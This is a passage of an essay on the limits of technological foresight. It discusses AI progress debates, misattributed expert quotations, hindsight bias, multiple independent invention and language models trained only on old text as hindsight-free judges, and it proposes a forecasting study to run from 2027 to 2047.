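If each piece of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces is acceptable 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1 per cent. The mathematics is right, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. Models can correct their own mistakes, and developers have trained recent ones to work through a problem at length before answering, which often improves the answer.

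Learning from few examples is a more serious difficulty. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, while engineers have spent more than two decades on self-driving cars. Kokotajlo sets out the strongest form of the argument that overcoming this difficulty requires a new idea, although he does not accept it. According to this argument, to transform society, AI must do jobs such as running a company, where examples are few and mistakes are expensive. The argument adds that researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as quickly as people do, and that larger networks improve at this only slowly. Kokotajlo suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as convincingly that flight had to wait for engines as efficient as birds.

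The teenager may also be a misleading example. A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay who has taught people to ride motorcycles noticed that students steer correctly without being told how or knowing that they do it. He suggests that they already have the necessary brain circuits and only have to connect them to the handlebars. If so, much of the learning took place during evolution, and the months of practice are only a small part of it.

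Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research is good at finding new ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on the transformer for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to displace old ones in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but points out that progress is still very fast by its preferred measures.

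Epoch AI publishes one such measure, an index that combines many benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. The record score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 155.1 on 11 December, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, the record would reach 158.5 on 5 March 2026, and the model released that day scored 158.6. The December score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the data can't support a prediction this precise, and three months is a very short test.

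Even a long unbroken trend would not show that AI needs no new concepts. The cost of computing kept falling after the war partly because engineers replaced valves with transistors. Models that work through problems before answering hold most of the recent records on Epoch AI's index. Whether researchers needed a new concept to continue that trend depends on whether one classes this approach as a new concept or as an improvement to language models. The historian's breakthroughs pose the same problem of classification. The two groups could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about which concepts, if any, were missing.

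### Aims that nobody has imagined

AI is good evidence about technologies with a known aim and a missing principle, but much poorer evidence about aims that nobody has yet imagined. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". That aim is broad enough to include translating, programming and proving theorems, so hardly any later use of AI can count as a new aim.

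The scored surveys do not measure coverage, because their questions are only about existing benchmarks. Brooks retired his prediction tables after eight and a half years. One reason he gives in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) is that many things had gone in different directions than everyone expected.

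## How far can claims about the limits of foresight be tested?

Brooks's remark about unexpected directions is a claim about what people once expected. Writers usually support such claims with a few quotations from experts who turned out to be wrong, but some of the best-known quotations are not genuine.

### Famous last words

People often quote Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the 1890s, as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Nobody seems to have found that sentence in anything he wrote, but his opinion was close to it. In a letter of 8 December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, printed on the website Aviation Quotations, he wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. He gave no reason, so he was stating what he expected rather than claiming that such flight was impossible.

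Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, is a worse example. He supposedly said that everything that can be invented has been invented, but his report for that year records a rise in the number of patents, and the magazine *Punch* printed almost the same words as a joke that year. The story may go back to an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who marvelled in 1843 at the number of inventions and wrote that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end".

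There is no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. The number may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and got eighteen.

Genuine denials are easy to find. In 1888 the naturalist Joseph Le Conte argued that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, that no machine will work as well as an animal, and that a flying machine with its engineer must weigh at least 300 pounds. He concluded that such a machine was physically impossible. He wrongly assumed that engines would never outperform muscle.

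But Aviation Quotations has roughly as many hopeful remarks as denials from the fifteen years before that flight. Wells, for example, wrote in 1901 that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950. A writer could select quotations from the collection to show either that nobody foresaw flight or that people expected it.

### What do three failures prove?

Better-documented cases have the same problem, as a debate among people who worry about AI showed. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an earlier essay, warned readers not to be reassured when leading scientists call a technology impossible or remote. Both used the same three examples: Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, given the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction; Fermi's "remote possibility" of 1939; and Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty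 years.

Michael Aird, a researcher who largely agreed with their conclusion, replied in 2020 that the examples support it less clearly than they seem to. Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's speech, so the timing was no coincidence. Rutherford may also have been hiding his real view to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Fermi had meant ten per cent, and things that unlikely sometimes happen. Wright made his remark privately, to his brother, and the only evidence for it is his own speech at a prize-giving in Paris in 1908.

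Several readers disagreed with Aird. One pointed out that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery, which makes technology look less predictable. Aird partly accepted this. Another argued that if an expert thinks something has a ten per cent chance but tells everyone it is remote, he misleads them as badly as if he had been wrong. A third complained that people can find an excuse for almost any failed forecast.

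Aird's best point is about how the examples were chosen. Suppose the record contains 1,000 expert denials and experts are wrong only 1 per cent of the time. About ten of the denials will be wrong, so a writer who wants three wrong ones will almost certainly find them, just as he would if experts were wrong half the time. Three denials picked at random would be much better evidence, because the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million if experts err 1 per cent of the time and one in eight if they err half the time.

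Kokotajlo answered that even hand-picked cases are evidence if there were few to pick from. If history contains only a hundred really important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies do so. The arithmetic is correct, but neither example is a clear case of surprise. Chanute and Langley expected the aeroplane, and scientists had been discussing atomic energy in public since 1903.

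### Hindsight

Everyone in this argument also knew how each case had turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome affects judgement. In one, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

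People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the probability people gave a Gurkha victory from about 21 to 38 per cent, so the effect did not depend on the report being true. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

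Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found something similar in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Asked later to recall their estimates, most overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

The same bias makes a successful invention look more obvious than it was. Modern readers of Francesco Lana's 1670 book know that people later flew by balloon, so his metal globes look like a near miss. Lalande would have seen them alongside Besnier's wings, Paucton's screws and other schemes that had failed. He could have found the balloon's principle in a library, but he may have had no reason to pick it out. The same doubt applies to Mahoney's case for text prediction.

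A fair test would show engineers a mixture of old proposals without revealing which ones worked. This is hard to do because engineers already know the outcome of some proposals, such as the balloon.

### When several people have the same idea

Historians can avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what people did at the time instead of judging what they could have done. If two people independently made the same invention, more than one person was clearly capable of it.

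*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas inferred that an invention depends more on what a culture already has than on one person's genius. Ogburn later directed the 1937 government report on technological trends.

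The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the norm. He thought many discoveries have only one name attached because other scientists give up when they see that someone else has published first. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries.

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's counts with a simple model. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, and several may reach for the same one. The chance that exactly *k* people choose a given apple is about

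1 ÷ (*e* × *k*!)

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The table applies this to 264 apples that at least two people chose.

| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's count | Expected from random picking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits well except for the largest groups. It treats every apple as equally easy to reach, yet 37 per cent are never picked, and 58 per cent of those that are picked are picked by only one person. So if several people make the same discovery, this is evidence that it was within reach, but a single discoverer is hardly evidence that it was not. For example, the fact that only Röntgen discovered X-rays does not show that nobody else could have.

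Critics object that Ogburn and Thomas were loose about what counts as "the same invention". Thomas Kuhn studied the dozen or so people credited with the conservation of energy and found that they had said quite different things. Similarly, Montgolfier and Charles both invented the balloon only if hot-air and hydrogen balloons count as the same invention. Even then, they did not work independently, since Charles began after hearing that the Montgolfiers had flown something. Defining inventions by their aim will produce many more multiple inventions than defining them by their principle or design.

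Even a clear case of independent invention shows only that inventors could reach the idea when they did, which may be too late to help a forecaster. Frank Whittle in England and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently developed jet engines in the 1930s, so the idea was within reach in 1937, when Ogburn's own committee left it off its shortlist.

### Models that have read nothing recent

The hindsight problem calls for a judge with no information about later events. Since 2025 several groups have tried to build one by training a language model only on text from before a chosen year. Economists had already built such models with recent cut-offs, to ensure that a model tested on old share prices had not been trained on text about what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists families of models with cut-offs between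 1999 and 2024.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). He would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version that covers other known breakthroughs.

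Hassabis meant this as a test of machines, but it also bears on premise 4. If a system that had read only what was in print by 1911 produced general relativity, what was in print was enough to derive it. Failure would show very little, because Einstein developed the theory from much the same starting point. By 1911 he had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier.

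The models built so far are far from passing. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their own TypewriterLM with four other models in *A Language Model from 1913*. They asked each model about well-known events from before and after its cut-off, and gave it easy multiple-choice questions in school science, where guessing gets about a quarter right. The science scores are for versions not trained in conversation.

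| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events it knew something about | Later events it knew something about | Science questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0% | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43% |
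| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 56% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with about half as many parameters as TypewriterLM, got 77 per cent of the science questions right.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also measured how surprising later history was to their model. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. If a model assigns probability *P* to a description that is *n* bytes long, its surprise is

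−log₂ *P* ÷ *n*

bits per byte. For a description of 100 bytes, a rise of 0.1 makes the text about a thousand times less probable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The surprise plotted in this curve depends partly on wording, so it does not measure how unforeseeable the events were. A description of the 1969 moon landing contains names and words that no text of 1930 used, and these raise the surprise even if the event was easy to imagine. Wording also affected test scores when Luo and colleagues rewrote modern questions in the prose of about 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 per cent.

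Asking the model for a forecast is not a much better test. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described 2026 as a world of railways, with steamships taking ten days between London and New York. The liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. The forecast is worse than what a newspaper reader of 1930 already knew, probably because much of the model's training text is far older than its cut-off. A test of foresight needs the best forecast anyone could have made, but such a model tends to produce what writers typically said.

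Levine and colleagues suggest asking the model for particular inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Chester Carlson's photocopying patent of 1942, but they have not reported a result. They also tested whether the model could write computer programs after being given a few examples. It succeeded only with single-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it was given a program that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the program that reverses the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus.

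### Leaks and thin libraries

Keeping later information out of a collection of old texts is hard. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts.

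Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue may date a volume by the year its journal began, so a volume from the 1960s passes the filter if the journal began before 1913.

The table may understate the leaks. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of only a fifth of the earlier events, which its training text presumably covered. If the same is true of leaked events, their true share is nearer 3 per cent than 0.6 per cent. Even smaller leaks could spoil a test of whether a model can make a discovery. A single page explaining general relativity could be enough, though it would make up only about a hundred-millionth of TypewriterLM's training text, which contains 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

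The tokens are also few by modern standards, since Meta trained LLaMa 3.1 on about 280 times as many. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13 per cent comes from Royal Society papers. The collection is in English, so it lacks Einstein's original papers, which were in German. Talkie had 260 billion tokens, and Levine and colleagues think they can find more than a trillion, but much of this text is badly transcribed. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Published text also leaves out Szilard's secret patent and engineers' private conversations.

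A more modest test might suit these models better. Researchers could briefly describe inventions in period language, half of them real and half plausible failures, and see which a model rates as more likely to work. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which reports on a classical Chinese model, mentions a similar study of whether a model can separate real events from invented ones. The training text in that study was not dated, so nobody can be sure what the model's training had already covered.

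### A test that starts now

A test that begins today avoids both hindsight and leaks, because nobody yet knows the outcome. Muehlhauser's advice covers how to write forecasts that someone can score. To measure coverage, the organisers must also decide in advance how they will choose the important technologies. They could proceed like this:

1. In January 2027, separate groups of engineers, historians, novelists and members of the public each register fifty aims, things that nobody can do now but that people will be able to do by 2047. They state a measurable threshold and a probability for each, and need not say how anyone will achieve it.
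2. On the same day, the organisers publish the rule for importance. A technology counts if no working example existed in January 2027 and if, by 2047, a tenth of the world's adults use it each year, or it accounts for half a per cent of world output, or fifty countries have passed laws about it.
3. In 2047, people who have not seen the registered aims apply the rule and draw up the list.
4. Other judges decide which technologies on the list each group had described.
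5. For every technology that all the groups missed, historians search a dated archive of text from 2026 to see whether anyone had already stated its aim, principle or design.

The numbers in the rule are arbitrary, but fixing them now stops anyone from later choosing technologies that suit the argument. The condition about laws is meant to include weapons, which can matter enormously even if few people use them. Vague aims are a bigger problem, since "people will communicate more easily" would cover almost anything. The organisers should reject any aim that an existing machine meets. They should also compare each group's coverage with the public's, to see whether the engineers' expertise helped.

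The result would be rough. If the list has twenty technologies and the engineers described eight, their coverage is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Twenty years is also a short time for a technology to go from having no working example to reaching a tenth of the world's adults, so the organisers should repeat the last three steps in 2067.

The archive search would help decide between the two readings of premise 4. If historians usually find the missing idea in a paper or patent from 2026, experts are overlooking things they could have described. If historians usually find nothing, that supports the stronger reading, though a failed search cannot prove that nobody could have had the idea.

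The prediction that the engineers will describe fewer than half of the important technologies could turn out to be wrong. No result could refute the weaker claim that there is some important technology nobody can yet describe, although one surprise would confirm it. Even if the groups had described every technology on the list for 2047, a believer could say that the missing one will arrive in 2060. MacIntyre's claim cannot be refuted either, because he would count any full statement of a new concept as its invention.
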